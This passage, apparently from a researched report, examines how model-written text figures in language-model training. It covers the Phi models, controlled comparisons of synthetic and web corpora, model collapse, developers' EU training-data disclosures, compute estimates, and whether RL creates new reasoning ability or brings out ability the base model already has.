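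Human web text remained necessary for factual recall. The team trained a 13-billion-parameter model without web text and compared it with phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the loss on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. This is probably because textbooks cover commonly taught material, while many obscure facts appear on only a few web pages and are unlikely to come up when a model writes about a given topic. The gains in code and mathematics are less clear evidence for synthetic text, because the new model also had newer and better synthetic data than phi-3.

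Abdin and colleagues ran shorter experiments of 1 trillion tokens to choose the final data mixture. Giving most of the budget to synthetic text raised the average score by 0.8 points over the mixture they eventually chose, but lowered TriviaQA by 3.0. Splitting that part of the budget between synthetic text and web pages left the average unchanged and raised TriviaQA by 6.9. They accepted a slightly lower average to protect factual knowledge. All the mixtures they report included synthetic text, so these experiments help in choosing how much to use but can't show what phi-4 would have lost without any.

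Even with web text restored, the finished phi-4 scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 7.6% for phi-3 and 39.4% for GPT-4o. Part of the drop from phi-3 may come from later training against hallucination, which can make a model decline to answer, so TriviaQA scores from before that training are better evidence of weak recall.

Phi-4 scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1% against 50.6%) and MATH (80.4% against 74.6%). Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. As with rejection sampling, filtering probably explains the higher scores. Contamination is unlikely to explain the math result, since phi-4 also outscored much larger models on math contests held in November 2024, after the team had collected its data. But phi-4 was tested after fine-tuning and preference training, which used its own responses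 as well as those of OpenAI models, so its scores can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

Human writing also remained important inside the pipeline. Human-written questions were substantially more effective for training than synthetic ones, and minor errors in the human source text made the documents a model derived from it much worse.

Later Phi models relied more on outside models. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft trained an experimental reasoning version of that model on chains of thought from larger reasoning models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Phi-4-reasoning learned from demonstrations by OpenAI's o3-mini, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that adding synthetic mathematics data improved the results of an otherwise identical fine-tuning run. GPT-4o and o4-mini rewrote faulty image captions for the newer Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B,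 according to Techzine's *Microsoft introduces open-source multimodal Phi-4 reasoning model*. Microsoft has since taken a different approach with a separate family of models. Its AI chief says the company trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from third-party models, according to The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026). That claim does not rule out the use of text from Microsoft's own models.

OpenAI's models were the main teachers throughout, so lineage exclusion would have allowed most of what made Phi distinctive, while total exclusion would not.

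### Natural, synthetic and mixed corpora compared

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison, training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct generated all the synthetic text in the main experiments. For each type of synthetic text, they trained models on data that was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic, filling the rest with unfiltered CommonCrawl pages. They measured the models' loss (average prediction error) on human text from 15 sources.

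Training on rephrased text alone worked no better than training on the web pages it came from, and training on model-written textbooks alone was clearly worse. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached a given loss with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens needed with web pages alone. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks never did.

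A speed-up of five to ten times sounds enormous, but a modest change in loss can produce it. Kang and colleagues describe the loss of a model trained on D tokens as

L(D) = B / D^β + E,

where E is the part that more data can't remove, and B and β describe how quickly the rest falls. If two corpora share the same β and E, they give equal losses when D_1/D_2 = (B_1/B_2)^(1/β). With β at 0.3, for example, a corpus that makes B 40% smaller needs about 5.5 times fewer tokens. Late in training the curve is nearly flat, so even a small reduction in loss would otherwise take a great deal of extra data.

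The comparison also overstates the benefit of synthetic text, because the baseline is unfiltered web pages, which frontier developers don't train on. Kang and colleagues liken their Wikipedia-style rewriting to aggressive filtering, so better selection of human text might produce some of the same speed-up, as with phi-1.

Kang and colleagues' poor results with textbooks don't necessarily contradict Phi's, because the two teams measured different things. Phi's benchmarks consist mostly of questions, and textbooks with exercises are good preparation for them. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts varied human writing, and their textbooks lacked many words common in it. Phi's team also used stronger generators and more elaborate filters, which may matter more for textbooks than for rephrasing.

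The effect of synthetic text also depends on the size of the model being trained. At a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens, the advantage of a mix with one-third synthetic textbooks over web text shrank as models grew, and high synthetic shares worked less well for larger models. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. These trends come from small models, and the projections go up to 400 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of the models tested.

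DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, compared several recipes on larger models. DatologyAI sells data curation, and the study presents its own method, BeyondWeb, which rephrases selected web pages in many formats. Each model trained on 60% pages from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and 40% synthetic text. The strongest rival was Nemotron-Synth, which consists of NVIDIA's rephrasings of high-quality pages. Scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

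| Training text | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With Nemotron-Synth | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

BeyondWeb leads Nemotron-Synth by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Both use rephrasing, so these gaps don't measure what a developer would lose by giving it up. BeyondWeb's lead of about 7 points over RedPajama is a closer measure, but it also includes the benefit of selecting better pages to start from.

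A less prominent result in the same study better isolates the effect of rephrasing. To reproduce an earlier method called WRAP, DatologyAI had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turn pages from RedPajama into questions and answers. Replacing 40% of the training text with these rewrites added 1.8 points for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The source pages were no better than the baseline's, so choosing better pages can't explain the gain.

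The study also tested whether synthetic text helps because it passes on a large model's knowledge. It compared simple summaries of web pages with Cosmopedia, an open collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct wrote from scratch. The summaries worked as well, which suggests that denser information can account for much of the benefit. Increasing the rephraser's size from 3 to 8 billion parameters brought only marginal gains, and its quality as a model did not predict the quality of its text. Kang and colleagues similarly found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters were not necessarily better.

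### When human text runs short

In those comparisons a developer could usually train on more human text instead. Synthetic text should be worth more when the only alternative is to read the same pages again, which brings rapidly diminishing returns after a few passes. Yu and Xiong describe the shortage as a ratio:

α = available human tokens / tokens needed for the best use of the compute.

A standard scaling rule is to use about 10 times more text with 100 times more compute. A developer with just enough text for its current model would therefore have an α of about 10% after that increase in compute.

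The SynPro experiments recreated this situation with small models and a well-filtered corpus. SynPro trains a model on human pages and rewritten versions of them until the model stops improving. RL then updates the generator, which rewrites the pages, by rewarding good writing, faithfulness to the source, and text that the current model can still learn from. The updated generator rewrites the whole corpus again, and training continues on the old and new text together. The generator began as OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a model from another developer.

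The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. "Fresh human text" is an idealized run trained on the same number of tokens as SynPro, all human-written and none repeated.

| Model size | Human tokens available (α) | Repetition | SynPro | Fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 0.4 billion (5%) | 43.6 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| 400M | 0.8 billion (10%) | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 400M | 1.2 billion (15%) | 47.3 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
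| 1.1B | 2.2 billion (10%) | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 2B | 4 billion (10%) | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

SynPro added about 4 points in each case. Yu and Xiong also convert the scores into effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same score in a single pass. At an α of 10%, SynPro yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition. At 15%, it yielded 8.6 times as many, so the multiple did not consistently rise as data became scarcer. The measure leaves out the computation used to train the generator and write the new text.

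It is surprising that rewritten text could beat fresh human text, but the results on individual tests suggest why. With the 2-billion-parameter model, SynPro led by 5.6 points on CommonsenseQA but trailed by 2.6 on HellaSwag, where fresh human text won at every model size. SynPro turns pages into questions and answers, and uses Flan, a collection of instruction-style tasks, to assess what the model still has to learn. Yu and Xiong state that this reference set does not overlap with the tests, but it probably still steers the generator towards the format that most of the tests use.

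In the setting with 0.8 billion human tokens, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between training on repeated text and training on fresh text. Plain rewriting with the same generator but no RL closed 39%, and SynPro without the reward for teaching the model something new closed 52%. DatologyAI likewise found that having a model continue existing web pages gave little improvement over repeating them.

These experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than frontier systems, and developers rarely disclose their true α. The practice has still spread, and DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rephrased text or benefiting from it.

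### Does training on model text cause collapse?

Models trained on model-written text can lose the rarer parts of human writing, a process called model collapse, but this depends largely on whether the new text replaces the human text or adds to it. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that mentions it at exactly the same rate writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If they replace the human documents, the next model then gets no training text about the disease, and each further round can lose something else. If the developer instead adds them to an equal number of human documents, the disease at worst becomes half as common. The experiments broadly fit this account. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text over a single round of training, though their textbook mixtures did show patterns that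 collapse theory predicts. Yu and Xiong always kept the human pages, and found that also keeping earlier synthetic text worked better than discarding it, closing 79% of the gap instead of 57%. Their rewrites were still slightly less varied than human writing. The risk of collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human text and ground synthetic text in it, but it doesn't imply that every mixture will do harm.

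### Training on text from the same lineage

Few of these experiments trained a model on text from its own developer's models:

| Experiment | Writer of the synthetic text | Same lineage as the trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | GPT-3.5 | no |
| phi-4 | chiefly its teacher, GPT-4o | no |
| Kang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | no |
| WRAP, as DatologyAI ran it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no |
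| Cosmopedia | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | no |
| SynPro | OLMo2-1B-Instruct, with further RL | no |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | a model trained on the same corpus | yes |

For rephrasing, the missing evidence may not matter much. If a small model from almost any family can rephrase text well enough, a developer under lineage exclusion could use another developer's model and probably lose little. But that model would still bring in knowledge from outside the text it rephrases. OLMo2-1B-Instruct had learned to write from a far larger corpus than the one it rewrote in SynPro, so SynPro doesn't establish that a developer could get the same benefit from scarce text alone.

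*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) addresses that question by using no outside teacher. The method finds pairs of related documents in the pretraining corpus and trains a model, the synthesizer, to write the second document of a pair when given the first. The synthesizer then writes new documents related to those in the corpus, which join the pretraining data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) attributes the variety of the new documents to the range of starting documents and to the many different documents that could relate to each. The synthesizer has no facts beyond those in the corpus, but it can learn how documents relate to one another, which a model trained on each document separately may miss.

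This did better than repetition and achieved about 43% of the gain from having 20 times as much unique text. It is the most relevant result for lineage exclusion, which would forbid the method. Narrow exclusion would allow it because the synthesizer and the final model are separate. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also uses a single model family, training 300-million-parameter models on text sampled freely from models of the same size. It recommends generating new text continually instead of repeating a fixed batch.

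*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses no human text in training. One model writes computer programs, and a second model, which starts with random parameters, learns to predict their output. RL rewards the first model for writing programs at the edge of what the second can learn. The second model's predictions of real human data improve steadily with more compute, although it has never trained on any. Program output does not count as machine-generated text in this report, but a model wrote the programs that produced this training data.

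## How much of frontier training uses model outputs today?

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic disclose that they train on text written by their own models. Meta discloses that it uses model-written text but does not identify the models. None of the five reveals how much of its training text came from models. The available numbers are mostly outside estimates, and they measure computation rather than text.

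### What five developers disclose

Most of this information comes from the summaries of training content that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these summaries must follow a template. In the section on synthetic data, developers state whether they used any, in which media, and which models generated it, but there is no field for the amount. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta each report a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top band. A developer whose text was 1% synthetic and one whose text was 60% synthetic could therefore fill in the template identically.

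These disclosures are recent. The December 2025 *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found no information on how xAI acquired its data, including whether it used models to generate any. In early 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published the training data summaries the EU requires. The EU began enforcing the requirement on 2 August 2026.

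OpenAI gives the most specific answer. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among those that wrote synthetic data for Astra. OpenAI also states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, so this text is the output of Astra's predecessors. Narrow exclusion would allow training on it, but lineage exclusion would not. Where specialized data is scarce, OpenAI also uses "specialized internal and third-party models", so some of the synthetic text comes from outside its own lineage.

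xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers the fine-tuned successor Grok 4.6, names Grok 4.3 as a generator. xAI's description of its other generators matches OpenAI's almost word for word. It is probably boilerplate, and weak evidence of what either company does in detail. xAI adds that its tutors, the staff who create training data, used its models to produce text and audio conversations for possible use in training.

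Google's answer is harder to interpret. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the company used the publicly available Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The released models probably generated text for later ones, since a model can't be publicly available before it is trained. But a single document covers the whole family, so outsiders can't tell which model was trained on which other model's outputs. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, criticizes the use of one summary for a whole family in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

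Anthropic gives only the types of generator it used, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, though its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds that some of the synthetic data came from "Anthropic models not available on the market". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card mentions "synthetic data generated by other models" without identifying their developers. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark attributes ideal responses and image captions to "a collection of generative AI models".

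AIAL scores the summaries for transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the section that covers synthetic data about 51 out of 100 for transparency and 41 for usefulness. AIAL's *Muse Spark* gives the same section of Meta's summary about 16 and 0.

Other official documents add little. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted by the research organization Open Future in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists "AI-generated synthetic data" among its sources without further detail. California's AB 2013 also requires public statements about training data, but PYMNTS described early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalized in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

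The EU summaries are least informative about RL. Anthropic lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its text types, and Google lists "reinforcement learning data". Neither mentions the responses the model writes during RL, which are the main text that narrow exclusion covers. The template also lets developers leave "dynamic datasets" out of their size estimates, and freshly sampled responses could plausibly count as one. The summaries therefore provide good evidence that developers train on their earlier models' outputs, but almost no evidence of how much the current model learns from its own.

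### Open weights do not mean open data

Developers that let anyone download their models don't always disclose more about their training data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for transparency, below GPT-6 Astra's C+ and Claude Opus 5's C. It gives Mistral Large 3 a C, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family a B, and two small models from Pleias an A+. These grades cover the whole summary of training data, so they don't measure how well a developer describes its synthetic data.

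AIAL found 80 summaries and identified another 46 models that seemed to need one but for which it could find none. Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models appear on neither list. The EU requirement has so far produced nothing that outsiders can use to estimate the share of model-written text in these three developers' training data.

Technical reports sometimes give the missing amounts. The phi-4 report shows that model-written text can make up most of the data in pretraining, and the R1 report shows the same for fine-tuning. But phi-4 is a small model whose developers set out to use synthetic text heavily, and R1 dates from January 2025, so neither model's share is a reliable estimate for a frontier model of late 2026.

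### Shares of computation

Computation gives another way to estimate how much developers rely on model outputs. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate how much some developers spend on post-training, which is all training after pretraining. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), published with the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu estimate what share of a company's research computing budget goes into the final training runs of the models it releases.

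| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's RL, relative to pretraining its base model | about 4% | calculated from DeepSeek's disclosed figures |
| Qwen's post-training, relative to pretraining | around 5% | inferred by Kourabi and Patel |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training at launch, relative to pretraining | likely under 5% | inferred by Kourabi and Patel |
| Final runs as a share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, 2024 | 9.6% | inferred by Denain and Wu |
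| Final runs as a share of Z.ai's R&D compute spending | 12.3% | disclosed spending, inferred cost of runs |
| Final runs as a share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending | 22.6% | disclosed spending, inferred cost of runs |

The first figure comes from two DeepSeek numbers. R1-Zero's RL run cost about $202,000 at $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek-V3's technical report lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining, which would cost about $5.3 million at the same price.

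Kourabi and Patel do not show how they arrived at their percentages, both of which cover SFT and preference training as well as RL. The shares are probably higher by late 2026, but there is no reliable public figure for how much higher. Google had increased its post-training for Gemini 3, though Kourabi and Patel still thought the amount was small relative to other leading developers. They also describe developers generally as concentrating on scaling up RL.

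A small share of computation can still have a large effect. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. If they are right, a rule against reasoning RL would have prevented much of that progress, but not all of it, because post-training also uses material that people write. For example, OpenAI works with experienced professionals to create data on real-world tasks, and Kourabi and Patel think it spends more on data overall than many other developers.

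In August 2026 OpenAI paused deployment-focused RL on its latest models. *GPT-6*, a tracking page, dates the pause to 14–28 August. There is no known public report that it affected capability.

### Why shares of text and computation differ

RL uses little text relative to its cost. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, they came to a little over 40 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain the base model. But RL added about 4% to the cost of training.

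One reason is that the model has to write each response before it can learn from it, and writing uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu convert computation into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × u × 3600) × price per GPU hour.

FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations, and u is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. The same arithmetic costs 2.5 times as much at a u of 10% as at 25%. Denain and Wu assume a lower u for RL than for pretraining because much of RL is generating text. RL's share of spending is therefore larger than its share of arithmetic.

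Synthetic text can make up a large share of a model's training data even when generating it takes a small share of the computation. Purely synthetic text supplied 40% of phi-4's pretraining tokens, but only 290 billion of those tokens were unique, and Microsoft trained on them almost 14 times. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on it. A model the size of phi-4 could therefore have generated the unique tokens with about 1% of the computation used in pretraining. The actual share must have been higher, because the pipeline also revised drafts and discarded some, and its main generator, GPT-4o, is probably much larger than phi-4.

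Neither share measures how much capability a developer could lose by excluding model outputs. Removing 0.3% of the tokens could do more damage than removing 40%, if the 0.3% included the text that taught the model to reason and the 40% was easy to replace.

### The rest of the research budget

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and other work, including models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of a final run, so the 10% includes the RL that produced released models but not the cost of generating synthetic data.

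There is no public breakdown of the 90%, so synthetic data could account for a large or a small part of it. The estimate does show that a final run's computation is a poor guide to how much a developer depends on model outputs, because a company might spend heavily on generating and filtering text that takes up only a small part of the final run.

The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs, with wide margins of error. Excluding the Hailuo video models lowers the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending from 22.6% to about 12%, but this understates the share because Hailuo's research costs are still in the total.

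One might expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their budget on final runs, because they can copy methods that others found by experiment and train on the outputs of stronger models. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai does not, so three companies are too few to show whether it is correct.

### How model outputs pass between generations

Even with complete records of spending, a developer would find it hard to separate its own outputs from its other training data. At DeepSeek, for example, an internal R1 model wrote some of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek-V3 then helped prepare the training data for the published R1. Removing the internal R1's data from DeepSeek-V3's training would therefore also change the text that DeepSeek-V3 supplied to the published R1. DeepSeek-V3 and the published R1 also share a base model whose web data contained answers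 from OpenAI's models.

The same mixing can begin before fine-tuning. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers keep the records of agents' actions from earlier training runs and reuse them in later stages, including mid-training. OpenAI pools data from its different programmes in this way. A new base model may have learned from its predecessors' RL before its own RL starts, which makes it a less clean baseline for measuring what RL adds.

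Models also help write the tasks. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, began with about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model wrote instructions for installing each project, and automatic tests then helped reduce the collection to 21,336 usable tasks. SWE-smith produces more tasks by having a model insert bugs into working programs. Whether total exclusion forbids these tasks depends on how strictly a developer applies it. In agentic RL, the model usually reads the text of a task without learning to reproduce it, so a developer could argue that it isn't training text.

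### Conversations and other developers' models

Conversations with users are another source. People write one side of a chat and a model writes the other.

| Developer | User interactions in training data | Stated period of web data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to user settings | March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | chats and coding sessions, with users' permission | March 2024 to July 2026 |
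| Google | chats with Gemini Apps | up to January 2025, with possible updates |
| xAI | conversations with Grok | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Meta | interactions with the model | up to June 2026 |

None of the five says whether it trains on the model's side of these conversations or only on what people wrote. But Mistral's documentation for Mistral Large 3, quoted by Open Future, lists both users' input and the output of Mistral's products as training data. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models, which could include text from unreleased models.

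xAI used anonymized workflow data from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI assistance. It places this data in the additional training for Grok 4.6 in its EU summary, but the model card for Grok 4.5 shows that xAI had already used Cursor data for that model. Records of people working with an AI assistant probably include model-written code. xAI does not identify the models that wrote it, so a reader can't tell how much of the data lineage exclusion would forbid.

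Some developers may also train on a rival's outputs without disclosing it. Denain and Wu recount that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. They also cite a finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai might have trained on Claude's responses deliberately, or GLM-5 might have picked up the name from AI-written web pages, so Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight.

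### Machine text on the web

All five developers train on web pages collected after chatbots came into wide use. Some of those pages may have been written much earlier, so the dates in the table don't measure how much of the text is machine-written. But the developers' own outputs had time to reach the web and be collected for training. Grok's outputs have a particularly direct route into xAI's training data, because xAI trains on posts from X, where Grok replies to users in public.

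The companies describe filters for things like quality, duplicates and illegal content. None mentions a filter for machine-written text or estimates how much of it remains. Meta lists summarization as one of its data preparation methods, which could add machine-written text if a model writes the summaries.

A detector could remove some of this text, but small error rates matter at this scale. Suppose that 30% of a 10-trillion-token crawl is machine-written, and that a detector catches 90% of the machine-written text while wrongly flagging 1% of the human writing. Removing everything it flags would cut 2.7 trillion machine-written tokens and 70 billion human ones. That would leave 300 billion machine-written tokens, about 4% of the remaining text and slightly more than all the unique, purely synthetic tokens in phi-4's training data. These rates are hypothetical, and a real detector could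 do better or worse, especially on text that people have edited.

Lineage exclusion raises a different difficulty, since a detector that separates human from machine text does not identify whose model wrote it. A developer could compare crawled pages with any records it still has of its own models' outputs. That would catch exact copies but miss many answers that people had paraphrased or translated. It would also miss text from the developer's open-weight models when other people run them themselves, because the developer never sees those outputs.

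## Does this training create ability or bring out what the base model has?

A base model that solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty already has some ability to solve it. If RL only makes such successes reliable, a developer that gave up RL might recover them by sampling more answers or writing a better prompt. All three exclusion rules permit this because they restrict what a developer trains on, not how it uses the finished model. If RL instead teaches the model to do things that no practical amount of sampling would produce, the developer loses those abilities.

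Some of the ability a base model already has may come from model-written text. Most of the language-model experiments on this question used base models from the Qwen family, which were probably trained partly on text rephrased by models. A developer that excluded all model outputs from training would start from a different and possibly weaker base model.

### What base models can do in many attempts

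The best-known evidence that RL brings out existing ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions, allowing up to hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. One RL model led its base model by nearly 30 points at one attempt but still fell behind with more attempts.

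Average accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during a single training run, as pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling from the RL model at a higher temperature, to make its answers as varied as the base model's, did not close the pass@256 gap.

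At high values of k, a model can also score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but that is too few problems to conclude much. Programming results showed the same trend, and they are harder to attribute to luck because a program has to pass every test.

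Yue and colleagues also checked whether the RL models reasoned in ways that were unfamiliar to the base model. For a response of T tokens to a problem x, they computed the base model's perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t)),

which is low when the base model gives each next token a high probability. The RL model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled text that the base model tends to write. This check covered only two AIME problems, and an average over a long response can hide a single decisive step. If the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, yet the base model would almost never write that response.

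In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and got right after RL. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 samples. But it could already solve these problems fairly often, as a single random sample was right 23.5% of the time on average and four samples contained a right answer 60% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems that the base model solves once in ten thousand attempts.

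Du and colleagues found that a short RL run on a related model that already followed instructions mainly taught it the answer format. The run greatly increased the share of answers in the required wrapper, but had much less effect on the share that were correct regardless of format. A further 2,000 training steps raised that second share from 30.0% to 40.8%. Short experiments may therefore make the effects of RL look more superficial than they are.

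Yue and colleagues found a different effect from distillation from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every k. A small model can thus gain abilities from text written by another developer's model that its own RL did not give it. The result doesn't show whether R1 got those abilities from its far larger base model or from its extensive RL.

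### Getting the gain without training

A high pass@k is useful to a developer only if something can pick out the correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run every sample and keep one that passes. New mathematics problems rarely come with known answers, and a majority vote among the samples helps only when the right answer is the most common one. For Mistral Medium 3, voting recovered only about a third of RL's gain on AIME 2024.

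*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a way to get better single answers from a base model without a verifier or further training. The method aims to sample each response x with a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the model writes x and α is greater than 1. This favours responses that are likely as a whole.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose every response has two tokens, and the model writes AB 40% of the time and BA and BB 30% each. With α at 4, sampling from the sharpened distribution starts with A about 61% of the time, because AB is the most likely complete response. Sampling at the equivalent temperature starts with A only about 16% of the time, because B is the more likely first token. In a reasoning problem, B might be a common opening that has no particularly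 good continuation.

A computer can't calculate p(x)^α for every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the new version x′ with the old version x. If the base model itself wrote the new ending, the program accepts it with probability min(1, (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1)).
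4. After several rewrites, the model adds the next block.

When α is 4, a new version half as likely as the old one has a one in eight chance of replacing it. With ten rewrites for each of 16 blocks, a response that fills every block requires generating about 43 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the delay as impractical for deployment and offers a variant that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates the rewriting near positions where the model is uncertain, since rewriting elsewhere changes little.

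Karan and Du report that their method nearly matches GRPO on MATH-500 and can beat it on tasks outside the RL training data, such as the programming problems in HumanEval. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it against their own RL models and added harder problems. The table gives single-attempt scores:

| Test | Model | Base, ordinary sampling | Base, most probable token | Base, sharpened sampling | After RL |
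|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, sharpened sampling recovered about a fifth to a quarter of RL's gain. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most probable token, which takes very little compute. Long answers seem to be part of the problem. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. How close the method comes to RL also depends on how good the RL model is, which may explain why the two groups disagree about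 MATH-500.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then looked for the choices that RL had changed. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of RL's gain. The base model wrote the rest of the text, but each substitution affected what it wrote next, and the responses became nearly twice as long.

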